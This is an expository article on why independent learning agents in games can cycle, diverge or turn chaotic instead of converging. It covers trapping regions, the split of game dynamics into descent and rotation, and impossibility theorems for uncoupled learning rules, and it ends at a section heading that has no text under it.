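# Trapping regions in multi-agent learning: keeping independent learners within safe bounds when they may not converge

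## Independent learners as one changing system

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several learning programs, called agents, share an environment and adjust their behaviour at the same time. Each agent normally tries to increase its own reward. If every agent updates from its own reward alone, with no central coordinator, the agents are independent learners. Because each agent is part of the environment in which the others learn, a method that reliably settles down when one agent learns alone may never do so in a group. A trapping region is a set of behaviours that such a group provably never leaves once it has started inside. *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023) applied this idea to multi-agent learning. It is an old idea from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies motion under a fixed rule.

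One example is a small road network in which four junctions at the corners of a city block each have their own traffic-light controller. Each controller divides a 60-second cycle between north–south and east–west traffic, so its policy is a single number, the seconds of green for north–south traffic. It tries a slightly different split, compares the queues on its own approach lanes, and moves the number a little in the direction that shortened them. But cars that clear one junction arrive at the next. When one controller lengthens its east–west green, more cars reach its neighbour down the road. The neighbour then changes its own split, which eventually affects traffic at the first junction.

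### From four updates to one map

The four numbers can be written as a list, for example x = (30, 25, 40, 30). This list is the joint policy, which represents the policies of all agents as one point in a space with N coordinates. Here N is 4. An agent that runs a neural network contributes one coordinate for each adjustable weight, so N can be very large, but the definitions stay the same.

In each round agent i computes a direction of change F_i(x) and moves its own part of the list along it:

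x_i ← x_i + γF_i(x)

For an agent that climbs the gradient of its reward R_i, the direction F_i(x) is the derivative of R_i with respect to x_i, in other words how fast the agent's reward would rise if it alone raised its number. The agent controls only x_i, yet F_i depends on the whole of x, because the other controllers' settings shape the queue that it sees. Stacking the four updates gives a single map,

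x → x + γF(x)

in which F is the learning operator and γ the step size. If F at the point above were (2, −1, 0, 4) and γ were 0.5, the next joint policy would be (31, 24.5, 40, 32). Repeating the map produces a sequence of joint policies, the learning trajectory. No controller needs to know this map, or even that the others exist. It is the analyst's description of what they do together.

In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) fit several common reinforcement learning methods into the same form. They also include generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. Their agents reduce costs instead of raising rewards, which only flips a sign. When γ is very small, the jumps approximate a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation ẋ = F(x), and much of the theory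 concerns this continuous version.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

A learning equilibrium is a joint policy x\* at which F(x\*) = 0. No agent's parameters change there, so agents that reach it exactly stay there.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. That is, R_i(x_i\*, x_−i\*) ≥ R_i(x_i, x_−i\*) for every agent i and every alternative x_i, where x_−i\* stands for the policies of all the other agents. If the inequality holds only for small changes, the equilibrium is local. For gradient learners with freely adjustable parameters, every Nash equilibrium is also a learning equilibrium, because a non-zero slope would give some agent a way to improve. Hard limits complicate this, because the slope at a best split of 60 seconds to nothing can still point past the limit. A learning equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

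Mazumdar and colleagues give a whole family of two-agent games in which learning settles on a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. One member has the costs

f₁ = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −½x₂² − 2x₁x₂

where agent 1 controls x₁, agent 2 controls x₂, and each reduces its own cost by gradient descent. The learning operator is F(x) = (−2x₁ − 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂), and it is zero only at (0, 0). Agent 1 has no reason to leave that point, since with x₂ at zero its cost is x₁². Agent 2 does have one: with x₁ at zero its cost is −½x₂², which falls whichever way it moves. So the origin is not a Nash equilibrium, even locally. Yet for small steps every trajectory spirals into it. The explanation lies in agent 1's response. As x₂ grows, agent 1's gradient pulls x₁ towards −x₂, its cheapest reply, and once x₁ equals −x₂ the direction of agent 2 is −x₂, straight back towards zero. Agent 2 would profit from leaving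 if agent 1 stood still, and agent 1 doesn't stand still.

Mazumdar and colleagues regard such points as artefacts of the learning algorithm and consider convergence to them undesirable. A proof that learning has stopped does not show that no learner could do better.

### Why one learner on one loss is the easy case

A single agent that reduces a single loss f by gradient descent follows the same kind of map, with F = −∇f. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) uses a strong general result for this case as the standard for measuring the multi-agent case. If f is twice continuously differentiable and meets two conditions, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges from any starting point to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The first condition is that f has compact sublevel sets, meaning that for any value c, the parameters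 with loss at most c form a closed and bounded set. This prevents the learner from sliding off to infinity while its loss keeps falling, as it would on f(x) = eˣ. The second is that the critical points are isolated from one another, which rules out endless drift along a flat valley floor. Analytic functions, those that equal their own power series, do not need this second condition. The step size is small enough if it is strictly between 0 and 2/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient (an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes from place to place) over the region where the loss is no higher than at the start.

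The argument turns on one inequality:

f(x − γ∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − γ(1 − γL/2)‖∇f(x)‖²

If γ is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. The learner therefore never leaves the region it began in, and it cannot return to a point it has left because the loss would have to rise. Above 2/L, a step can overshoot the minimum by so much that the loss increases. For f(x) = x², L is 2 and the limit on γ is 1. A step size of 0.75 sends x to −0.5x, which is past the minimum but closer to it. At γ = 1 the learner alternates between x and −x forever, and at 1.2 each step is 40 per cent longer than the last. The critical point in the theorem need not be the lowest point, or even a minimum.

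Letcher calls the falling loss a measure of progress. It is similar to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until an equilibrium is reached, and so proves convergence. Independent learners generally have no such quantity. Each agent's step would lower its own loss if the others held still, but all the agents move in the same round, and the others' moves may raise that loss by more than the agent's own step lowers it. Potential games are an exception, because in them F is the gradient of a single function. For example, if each of the four traffic controllers received the total waiting time in the whole network as its cost, the game would be a potential game and the theorem would apply as before. If each controller's cost depends only on its own queue, the game may not be a potential game.

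### Four ways for joint learning to go

The two-agent game with costs f₁ and f₂ shows most of the possibilities when only the step size γ changes. Starting from (1, 0) with γ = 0.1, the trajectory spirals inward and covers nearly all the distance to the origin in a hundred steps. The joint policy converges, meaning that x itself approaches one fixed point. With γ = 0.6, the trajectory diverges, spiraling outward and doubling its distance from the origin about every twelve steps. Policies with hard limits cannot literally diverge, but learning can still push an agent against a limit. For a traffic light, that may mean one street never gets a green light.

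When γ is exactly 0.5, the joint policy moves around an ellipse. Both coordinates keep swinging between about −1.5 and 1.5, so the motion is bounded but does not converge. The average of all joint policies visited so far does converge, to (0, 0), so the same trajectory also shows the fourth outcome, convergence of the time average.

Much of the classical theory concerns the time average of play rather than the play itself. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the time average converges to a Nash equilibrium if both players' regret vanishes. Regret is the gap between what a player earned on average and what its best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), examines the play itself for a broad family of such learners in continuous time. It shows that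 if the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In matching pennies, the usual example, each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time, and the players' probabilities circle that point and average out to it. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends this result to zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability.

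The average is a poor guide to safety, since a green time that swings between 5 and 55 seconds averages 30. The average also may not converge if the payoffs themselves vary, for instance with the time of day. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) found that convergence can fail in very simple periodic games even though the equilibrium never moves. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) shows that, in the class of games it treats, the average fails to converge only when the learners' own oscillation has the same frequency as the game's. At that frequency, the swings keep growing and the average circles the equilibrium.

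Attractors help distinguish several kinds of bounded motion. An attractor is a set of states that trajectories from the surrounding region approach and then do not leave. The simplest is a single point, like the bottom of a bowl where a marble settles. Another is a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby learning trajectories approach and then follow. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle because its pendulum gradually returns to its regular swing after a push. A frictionless pendulum has none because it keeps whatever swing the last push gave it. The ellipse at γ = 0.5 is like the frictionless pendulum's motion, so it is not a limit cycle.

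Gradient learners can have limit cycles. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook equation with a limit cycle, is gradient learning in a two-player game. For example, the agent that controls x can have cost −xy and the agent that controls y can have cost xy − ½(1 − x²)y². The only learning equilibrium is the origin. In continuous time, trajectories that start near it wind outward, those that start far away wind inward, and all end up on the same loop, along which x swings between about −2 and 2. A smaller step restored convergence in the earlier game, but it would not do so here because the loop is already present in the limit of infinitely small steps.

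With more dimensions, the motion can become chaotic, meaning that it stays bounded but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so long-range prediction fails. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in simulations of rock–paper–scissors between two players who reinforced whichever moves had done well. They varied the payoff for a tie, in favour of one player and against the other. When ties were worth nothing, the motion was regular. With a tie payoff of 0.25, three of the five starting points in their table gave chaotic trajectories; with 0.5, four did. The players' average payoffs equalled those at the Nash equilibrium, but their payoffs in single rounds varied more around that average than they would have at the equilibrium. These learners had perfect memory, and their dynamics were conservative, with no attractor. Sato and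 Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, let memories fade and found that the dynamics were then generally no longer conservative and could show limit cycles as well as chaos.

Letcher uses "cycle" for any bounded trajectory that fails to converge, including chaotic ones, whereas in dynamical systems a limit cycle is the closed loop just described.

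### Settling down and staying within bounds

Whether learning stays within safe bounds is a separate question from whether it converges, as the two-agent game shows. In the run with γ = 0.1, which converges, agent 2 starts and finishes at zero, but x₂ reaches 0.98 by the ninth step. If safety required x₂ to stay below 0.5, this run would break the limit before converging. The run with γ = 0.5 never converges, but neither coordinate goes beyond 1.6.

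Larger systems can also stay bounded without converging. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) shows that one family of learning systems has a set that trajectories never leave and time averages that converge, even though the motion itself is chaotic. In *Smooth markets*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) proved under fairly mild assumptions that gradient learning stays bounded in a broad class of games built from pairwise zero-sum interactions. Letcher then constructed a game in that class where a wide range of gradient methods, given small enough steps, almost surely stay bounded and never converge.

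Engineers may not always need learning to converge. Czechowski and Oliehoek observe that a traffic network need not settle on one final setting, provided that every direction always gets at least a few seconds of green, so that no driver waits indefinitely at a red light and pedestrians can cross. Without such an assurance, someone would have to supervise a non-convergent learning process for as long as it ran.

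A designer who cannot guarantee that independent learners will converge may still be able to guarantee that they stay within safe bounds. Convergence means that the joint policy approaches one fixed point, while containment means only that it stays in a given set forever. A proof of containment does not establish whether the learners inside that set come to rest, circle or wander chaotically.

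## Why learners that each follow their own reward can cycle or diverge

When a traffic controller adjusts its green time, it also changes which split is best for its neighbours. All four controllers may therefore adjust in the right direction every round, given the traffic they have just seen, and still never get closer to a split that suits them.

In the smallest game with this property, agent 1 controls a number x and has the loss xy, while agent 2 controls a number y and has the loss −xy. The game is zero-sum, and (0, 0) is its only learning equilibrium and its only Nash equilibrium. The slope of agent 1's loss with respect to x is y, so gradient descent lowers x whenever y is positive. The slope of agent 2's loss with respect to y is −x, so gradient descent raises y whenever x is positive. The learning operator is therefore F(x, y) = (−y, x).

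Suppose agent 1 controls x and has loss xy, agent 2 controls y and has loss −xy, and each follows the gradient that lowers its own loss. At (1, 0), agent 1 has no reason to move, since its loss is zero at any x, but agent 2 raises y. Once y is positive, agent 1 lowers x, and when x passes zero, agent 2 starts to lower y again. In continuous time the joint policy moves around a circle, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is always zero. Agent 1's loss changes at the rate x² − y². Its own movement contributes the −y² and agent 2's movement contributes the x², so agent 1's loss rises during the half of each lap when x² is larger than y².

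The joint policy in this game returns to its starting point after each cycle, so any function of the joint policy also returns to its starting value. No such function can decrease at every moment, so the convergence proof for a single loss, which relies on the loss decreasing, does not apply.

### Descent and rotation

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference from the single-loss case using a matrix of second derivatives, J, an approach introduced in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which agent i's slope changes when agent j raises its number. With a single loss, the matrix is symmetric, which means that nudging the second parameter changes the slope along the first as much as nudging the first changes the slope along the second. With several losses, the entries at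 (i, j) and (j, i) come from different functions and can differ, as in the xy game, where J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

Like any square matrix, J splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. If the losses are quadratic and the equilibrium is at the origin, then F(x) = −Jx, and the squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate −2x·(Jx). Since x·(Ax) is always zero, only S can change this distance. S moves the joint policy toward the equilibrium where x·(Sx) is positive and away from it where x·(Sx) is negative, while A turns the joint policy around the equilibrium. In the xy game S is zero, so the joint policy only rotates.

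In the game with costs f₁ and f₂ from the previous section, S has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −1), and A has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). On its own, S would shrink x₁ and make x₂ grow without bound. But A adds a rotation fast enough to carry any growth along x₂ into the x₁ direction, where the stronger shrinkage removes it, so the game converges for small steps.

Letcher and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if S is zero everywhere, after the equations of classical mechanics that describe frictionless motion. Continuous-time learning in such a game conserves ½‖F‖². For the xy game, this is half the squared distance from the origin, so the learners keep circling the origin at a constant distance.

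Conflict of interest, as in a zero-sum game, is neither necessary nor sufficient for rotation. If agent 1 has the loss x² + y² and agent 2 has −(x² + y²), the game is zero-sum, but J is symmetric and the game is a potential game with potential x² − y². Agent 1's x goes to zero, while agent 2's y goes to infinity without any rotation, because the potential has no lower bound. The losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y do not sum to zero, yet learning circles the point (a, b) forever.

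A falling quantity can also exist when the matrix is asymmetric. *Generalized potential games* (2019) shows that a single potential exists if positive weights on the agents' losses can make the matrix symmetric. For example, the losses x² + xy and y² + 3xy give J the rows (2, 1) and (3, 2). Multiplying agent 1's loss by 3 makes both off-diagonal entries 3, and the function 3x² + 3xy + y² falls along every continuous-time trajectory until learning reaches the origin. No positive weights can make the matrix symmetric for the xy game, because its off-diagonal entries have opposite signs.

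The split applies to the matrix at each joint policy. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that, in general, one cannot write the game itself as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game. In a Hamiltonian game S is zero everywhere, which forces A to be the same matrix at every point. Adding a Hamiltonian game to a potential game can therefore only produce a constant rotation, but in most games the rotation varies across joint policies.

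Letcher cites a lemma by Balduzzi and colleagues that every continuous dynamical system is simultaneous gradient descent in some game, so giving each agent its own loss does not restrict how the agents' parameters can move together. To produce any desired motion F, we can set agent i's loss to the integral of −F_i with respect to its own parameter. The Van der Pol oscillator from the previous section can be produced this way, and so can a chaotic weather model.

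### What a finite step does to a circle

Real learners take steps, and if both agents in the xy game step at the same time, the circle becomes an outward spiral. The update is

x ← x − γy and y ← y + γx

where both right-hand sides use the old values. Squaring and adding gives a new squared distance of (1 + γ²)(x² + y²). Each step follows the tangent to the circle, and a tangent leads outside it. With γ = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step. After 100 steps the distance is about 1.6 times what it was at the start, and after 1,000 steps about 145 times.

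A smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it. One lap takes about 63 steps at γ = 0.1 and adds 37 per cent to the distance from the equilibrium. At γ = 0.01 it takes about 628 steps and adds 3 per cent. If the step shrinks over time, with γ = 0.1/t in round t, the total growth stays below 1 per cent, but the distance still never falls and the joint policy keeps turning, more and more slowly. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) reports an earlier proof by Bailey and Piliouras that a family of learners moves away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games, whatever the step sizes and even if the two agents use different rules.

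The same arithmetic explains the threshold at γ = 0.5 in the game with f₁ and f₂. If we measure distance using suitable ellipses instead of circles, each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 − γ + 2γ². The −γ comes from descent and the 2γ² from overshooting, and they cancel at γ = 0.5.

Even when the agents converge despite the rotation, it can make learning very slow, a problem that Letcher and colleagues list separately from cycling. Suppose we add a small penalty for large parameters to the xy game, 0.05x² for agent 1 and 0.05y² for agent 2. Without the xy terms, each agent would converge with any step size below 20. With them, the step size must be below about 0.2.

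Alternating steps have a different effect. Agent 1 moves first, and agent 2 then responds to the new x:

x ← x − γy, then y ← y + γx

With alternating play, the quantity x² + y² − γxy stays constant, which Bailey and colleagues proved in a more general form. For step sizes γ below 2, this confines the joint policy to an ellipse, so the learners stay bounded but never converge. With γ = 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the distance stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) had already found that alternating play stays bounded in games of this type, and that it converges if each step also subtracts a well-chosen fraction of the previous step. For games in which each agent has many parameters, *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that alternating play stays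 bounded for small enough steps, while simultaneous play diverges at any step size.

Bailey and colleagues also studied how the area of a patch of starting points changes as the learners update. Simultaneous steps enlarge the area, by a factor of 1 + γ² per round in the xy game, while alternating steps preserve it. A patch of constant area confined to a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions, and from this they derive the same endless recurrence that Mertikopoulos and colleagues found in continuous time. Constant area also means that nothing pulls the joint policy back after a disturbance, as with the frictionless pendulum.

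Turn-taking is common when one programmer trains two neural networks against each other, since it avoids storing the old parameters, but four controllers at four junctions would need a way to agree on whose turn it is. Other fixes require more information. Letcher and colleagues add a correction built from A, which in the xy game points at the origin and turns the spiral inward. Computing it takes second derivatives that involve the other agents' losses, which independent learners do not have.

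### Why averages can settle when play does not

Rearranging the simultaneous update gives a formula for the average. Each round adds γx to y, so the sum of all the x values after T rounds is (y_T − y₀)/γ, and their average is

(y_T − y₀)/(γT)

Because y records the running total of x, the swings in x cancel if y stays bounded: the numerator of the average is then bounded while the denominator grows, so the average goes to zero. For alternating steps with γ = 0.1, an almost identical formula puts both averages within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 rounds, though the joint policy is still at distance 1.

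The condition that play stays bounded matters because the average joint policy can otherwise move away from the origin, even after approaching it. With simultaneous steps from (1, 0), the average is about 0.26 from the origin after 100 rounds but about 1.44 from it after 1,000, which is farther than the starting point.

Players who choose probabilities cannot diverge in this way, and the general argument for them uses regret. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed policy played against the opponent's average policy would earn player 1 more than ε above its actual average payoff. The same holds for player 2, and the two players' payoffs sum to zero, so if both adopted their average policies, neither could gain more than 2ε by changing alone. As ε shrinks, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, but the argument does not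 establish where play is in any particular round.

How fast the averages converge depends on whether the players update in turn or simultaneously. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when players alternate, using small steps of constant size, the error of the averages after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T, provided the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. The paper's numerical worst-case calculations suggest that simultaneous updates can do no better than 1/√T. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, rather than ten times as many.

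The regret argument applies only to two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs are linear in each player's policy. Neural networks don't meet the linearity condition, since averaging many weight settings may produce a network that behaves like none of them.

### Cycles and chaos in particular games

The oldest well-known failure occurs in fictitious play, where each player counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) describes how Shapley showed in 1964 that play can spiral away from the equilibrium in ever longer cycles in a game with three moves per player, similar to rock–paper–scissors.

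In a standard version of Shapley's game, the row player scores a point if the two moves match, and the column player scores a point if its move comes right after row's in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1. Otherwise neither scores. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time. If both start with move 1 and keep their current move when tied, column soon shifts to the next move, row follows, and the pattern repeats. The successive combinations last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Because each run is about 1.5 times as long as the one before, it always makes up a large share of the whole history, and the frequencies never settle. Row has played move 1 in 43 per cent of rounds after round 74 and in 64 per cent after round 118.

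Fictitious play converges when each player has two moves and the game has a single mixed equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues studied when other learners fail to converge in games of that size. They used experience-weighted attraction, a model in which each player keeps a score for each move, lets old scores fade, and favours the higher-scoring move more or less strongly. In some games, such as matching pennies, best responses form a cycle because each player's best reply gives the other a reason to switch moves. Two of the 16 ways to order the payoffs in a 2 × 2 game produce such a cycle. Play failed to converge when the game had this cycle and the players also adapted quickly, meaning they had long memories and strongly preferred the higher-scoring move. It instead settled into limit cycles or, more surprisingly for such small games, became chaotic. Players with short memories or weak preferences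 did converge, though sometimes to a point far from the Nash equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove their recurrence theorem for zero-sum games using the same two facts that hold in the alternating xy game. The motion preserves volume, and it conserves a quantity that acts like a distance from the equilibrium. Their learners maximise the total reward of past rounds minus a penalty that keeps them from committing fully to one action. The preserved volume is that of a set of running payoff differences between actions, not of a set of policies. The theorem also covers networks of players who compete in pairs, if the network game has an equilibrium that uses every action.

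If a two-player game has no equilibrium that uses every action, the conserved quantity falls for a while. The players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, which the paper describes as a fairly restrictive condition.

The chaos that Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in rock–paper–scissors learning is of this conservative type. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) notes that every trajectory in their game stays at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from the equilibrium.

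Large congestion games become chaotic for a different reason. In the model of *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, a large population of drivers chooses between two routes, each of which gets slower in proportion to its traffic. If x is the share on the first route and b its equilibrium share, the next share is

x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

where a grows with the number of drivers and with how strongly they react. Congestion games are potential games, so with infinitely small steps the share would simply move to b. The trouble is overshooting. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b = 0.4 and a = 20 that factor is −3.8, and a share that starts at 50 per cent goes to 12, 97, 0.04 and then 53 per cent. Everyone reacts to the same traffic jam at once.

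Adapting the step size did not prevent chaos in the congestion game. The drivers in the model take smaller steps when one route has been clearly better on average and larger ones when the routes have been about equal, in the hope of finding something to exploit. The paper proves that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often. Such a set can be a negligible fraction of all starting points, so the theorem does not show that a typical start behaves this way. A related rule, Win or Learn Fast, stabilises learning in all 2 × 2 games, but it requires each player to know its own equilibrium policy.

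Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players learning in games whose payoffs were drawn at random and then held fixed. They found single and multiple fixed points, limit cycles and chaos. In games with very many actions, the range of learning parameters for which play converges shrank to nothing as the number of players grew. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in human play too, in groups of laboratory subjects who met in random pairs, whereas equilibrium theory predicts fully random choices.

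But learning may behave differently in games that people design than in randomly drawn ones. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* that simple learning algorithms have converged across a wide range of auction models. They show that two standard conditions that would each guarantee convergence fail in the first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Gradient learning still reached the equilibrium from every starting point in their numerical experiments. Failure to prove convergence is therefore weak evidence that learning will cycle.

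### Whether cycling makes the agents worse off

In the zero-sum games above, cycling does not lower the players' average payoffs, but in congestion games it can. If two routes each have a travel time equal to their share of the traffic, and one carries a share x, the average driver's time is x² + (1 − x)², which is 0.5 at an even split. If x alternates between 10 and 90 per cent, it still averages 50 per cent, but the average travel time is 0.82. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* reports the same kind of loss in its own model, where chaotic learners do worse on average than at equilibrium. The paper describes this as more worrying than chaos in zero-sum games, because the agents' interests are closely aligned and they still fail to coordinate.

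Cycling can also leave the agents better off. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studied a game with a single Nash equilibrium that learners circle instead of reaching, and found that the players' total payoff is higher in the cycle than at the equilibrium. In Shapley's game, for example, players at the equilibrium choose combinations that score nothing in a third of rounds, so together they earn two-thirds of a point per round on average. The cycle never visits those combinations, so together they earn a full point every round.

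Letcher accepts that cycles may have some significance in game theory, but objects that agents don't produce consistent results if they keep oscillating. Total welfare also does not show how the players share it. In Shapley's game, the column player goes 29 rounds without a point, then the row player goes 44, then the column player goes 66, and the waits keep growing.

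## What no learning rule can guarantee

In the xy game, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward, but alternating steps stay bounded and some corrected methods converge. The failure of one method therefore leaves open whether another would always work. Several theorems rule out such a method within whole classes of learning rules. The scope of each theorem depends on the learning rules it covers, the games it uses and its definition of success.

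### Learners that do not know each other's rewards

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if the way an agent changes its policy does not depend on the other agents' reward functions. Agent i's update F_i may depend on the current joint policy x and its own reward function R_i, but not on R_j for any other agent j. Independent learners are uncoupled, whether they use gradient steps or fictitious play.

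A coupled rule can converge easily. If a game has a single Nash equilibrium x\*, the rule ẋ = x\* − x takes the agents straight to it from any start. But x\* depends on everyone's rewards, so the agents need to know everyone's rewards to follow the rule.

The theorem states that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. It covers smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and respond only to the current joint policy. A rule counts as convergent only if all small deviations from the equilibrium shrink at an exponential rate. Earlier impossibility results, beginning with Shapley's, concerned agents who respond to the current situation in a roughly payoff-improving way, but this theorem does not assume that agents try to increase their rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the lack of information about other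 agents' rewards prevents convergence, however agents use the information they have.

One of their two proofs uses a three-player game introduced by James Jordan in 1993. Each player has two actions, A and B. Player 1 scores a point for choosing a different action from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player plays A half the time.

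Suppose we now raise player 3's reward for playing A against player 1's B slightly, to 1.05 points. Player 3 is then indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays A 51.2 per cent of the time, so the equilibrium moves to (0.512, 0.5, 0.5). A convergent rule must come to rest at this new point, so F₁ must be zero there. Player 1's own rewards have not changed, and its rule cannot depend on player 3's rewards, so F₁ must also be zero at (0.512, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game. The same argument works for any other value near one half. When the other two players are at one half, player 1 therefore stays at any such value instead of returning to its equilibrium policy.

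The Jacobian of F is the matrix of the rates at which each F_i changes with each x_j. Small deviations from an equilibrium shrink where the real part of the corresponding eigenvalue is negative and grow where it is positive. Convergence of the required kind needs all the real parts to be negative, so the eigenvalues must have a negative sum. But that sum equals the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries, which are all zero in Jordan's game because F_i does not change with x_i near the equilibrium for any of the three players. This contradiction shows that no uncoupled rule can converge in Jordan's game and in all its neighbours.

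Under gradient learning, the operator is F(x) = (1 − 2x₂, 1 − 2x₃, 1 − 2x₁), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the players' probabilities of playing A. Its Jacobian has eigenvalues −2 and 1 ± i√3. One kind of deviation from equilibrium dies out, but the others spiral outward, growing about 2.7-fold per unit of time until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

The other proof shows that the problem also arises when players do not randomise. Two agents each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each agent's best reply is the point twice as far out as the other's, in the same direction. Further out, the best replies also rotate, which leaves the centre as the only equilibrium. An agent cannot tell whether its opponent is also reacting or simply prefers one fixed point. To converge when the opponent prefers a fixed point, the agent must move towards its best reply. If both agents do this from the same point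 z near the centre, each moves towards 2z, away from the equilibrium.

In both examples, the theorem holds even if the only games allowed are those with payoffs arbitrarily close to the original's, so restricting rewards to a narrow range does not help. Limiting the games to a special class can help, because knowing the class gives each agent information about the others. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, each player can work out the opponent's rewards from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell note that convergent uncoupled rules exist for these games and for two-player potential games.

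Uncoupled learners can also reach a weaker target, correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions. If a mediator drew a joint action from this distribution and privately told each agent its part, no agent would gain by disobeying. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination has to come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

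### Random search and memory

The theorem does not cover agents that act at random or remember the past. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled agents can find equilibria if they experiment at random and have some memory. If a game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which every player sticks to one action, the agents need to remember only the last two rounds.

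For example, suppose an agent repeats its action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the group has played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, everyone repeats forever. If the group has played any other combination twice in a row, at least one agent keeps picking at random, and once any agent changes action, everyone picks at random in the next round. Eventually the group plays a pure equilibrium twice in a row.

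This is a blind search, and it can take an extremely long time. With ten agents and five actions each, a random draw hits a given combination about once in ten million rounds, and the rule above needs two such hits in a row. Before they converge, the agents may try any combination of actions, including ones a designer wants to exclude, so this guarantee of eventual convergence does not ensure that they stay within safe bounds.

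Memory can also help without randomness. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) study agents that keep extra internal variables alongside their policies. An agent can use these variables to track how its payoff p is changing, and then respond to the forecast p + γṗ instead of the current payoff. Here ṗ is the payoff's rate of change and γ is how far ahead the agent looks. The agent doesn't need to know the other agents' rewards.

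Earlier work had shown that anticipation of this kind can lead players to the equilibrium in Jordan's game. With gradient learning and a sufficiently fast estimate of the trend, a look-ahead of 0.5 time units is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one. But if we divide all the payoffs by four, the players move more slowly, so the same look-ahead is too short and they spiral outward again.

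Toonsi and Shamma prove that no single higher-order gradient rule converges to equilibrium in every game. For any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, some higher-order gradient rule converges to it from nearby starting points, even if the payoffs change slightly. A designer who knows the game can therefore choose a suitable rule. But every such rule fails in some rescaled version of Jordan's game. Some equilibria also require rules that would be strange models of learning. For example, when two players want to choose the same one of two actions, a higher-order gradient rule can reach the mixed equilibrium only if its internal variables are unstable on their own.

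### Equilibria that form a loop

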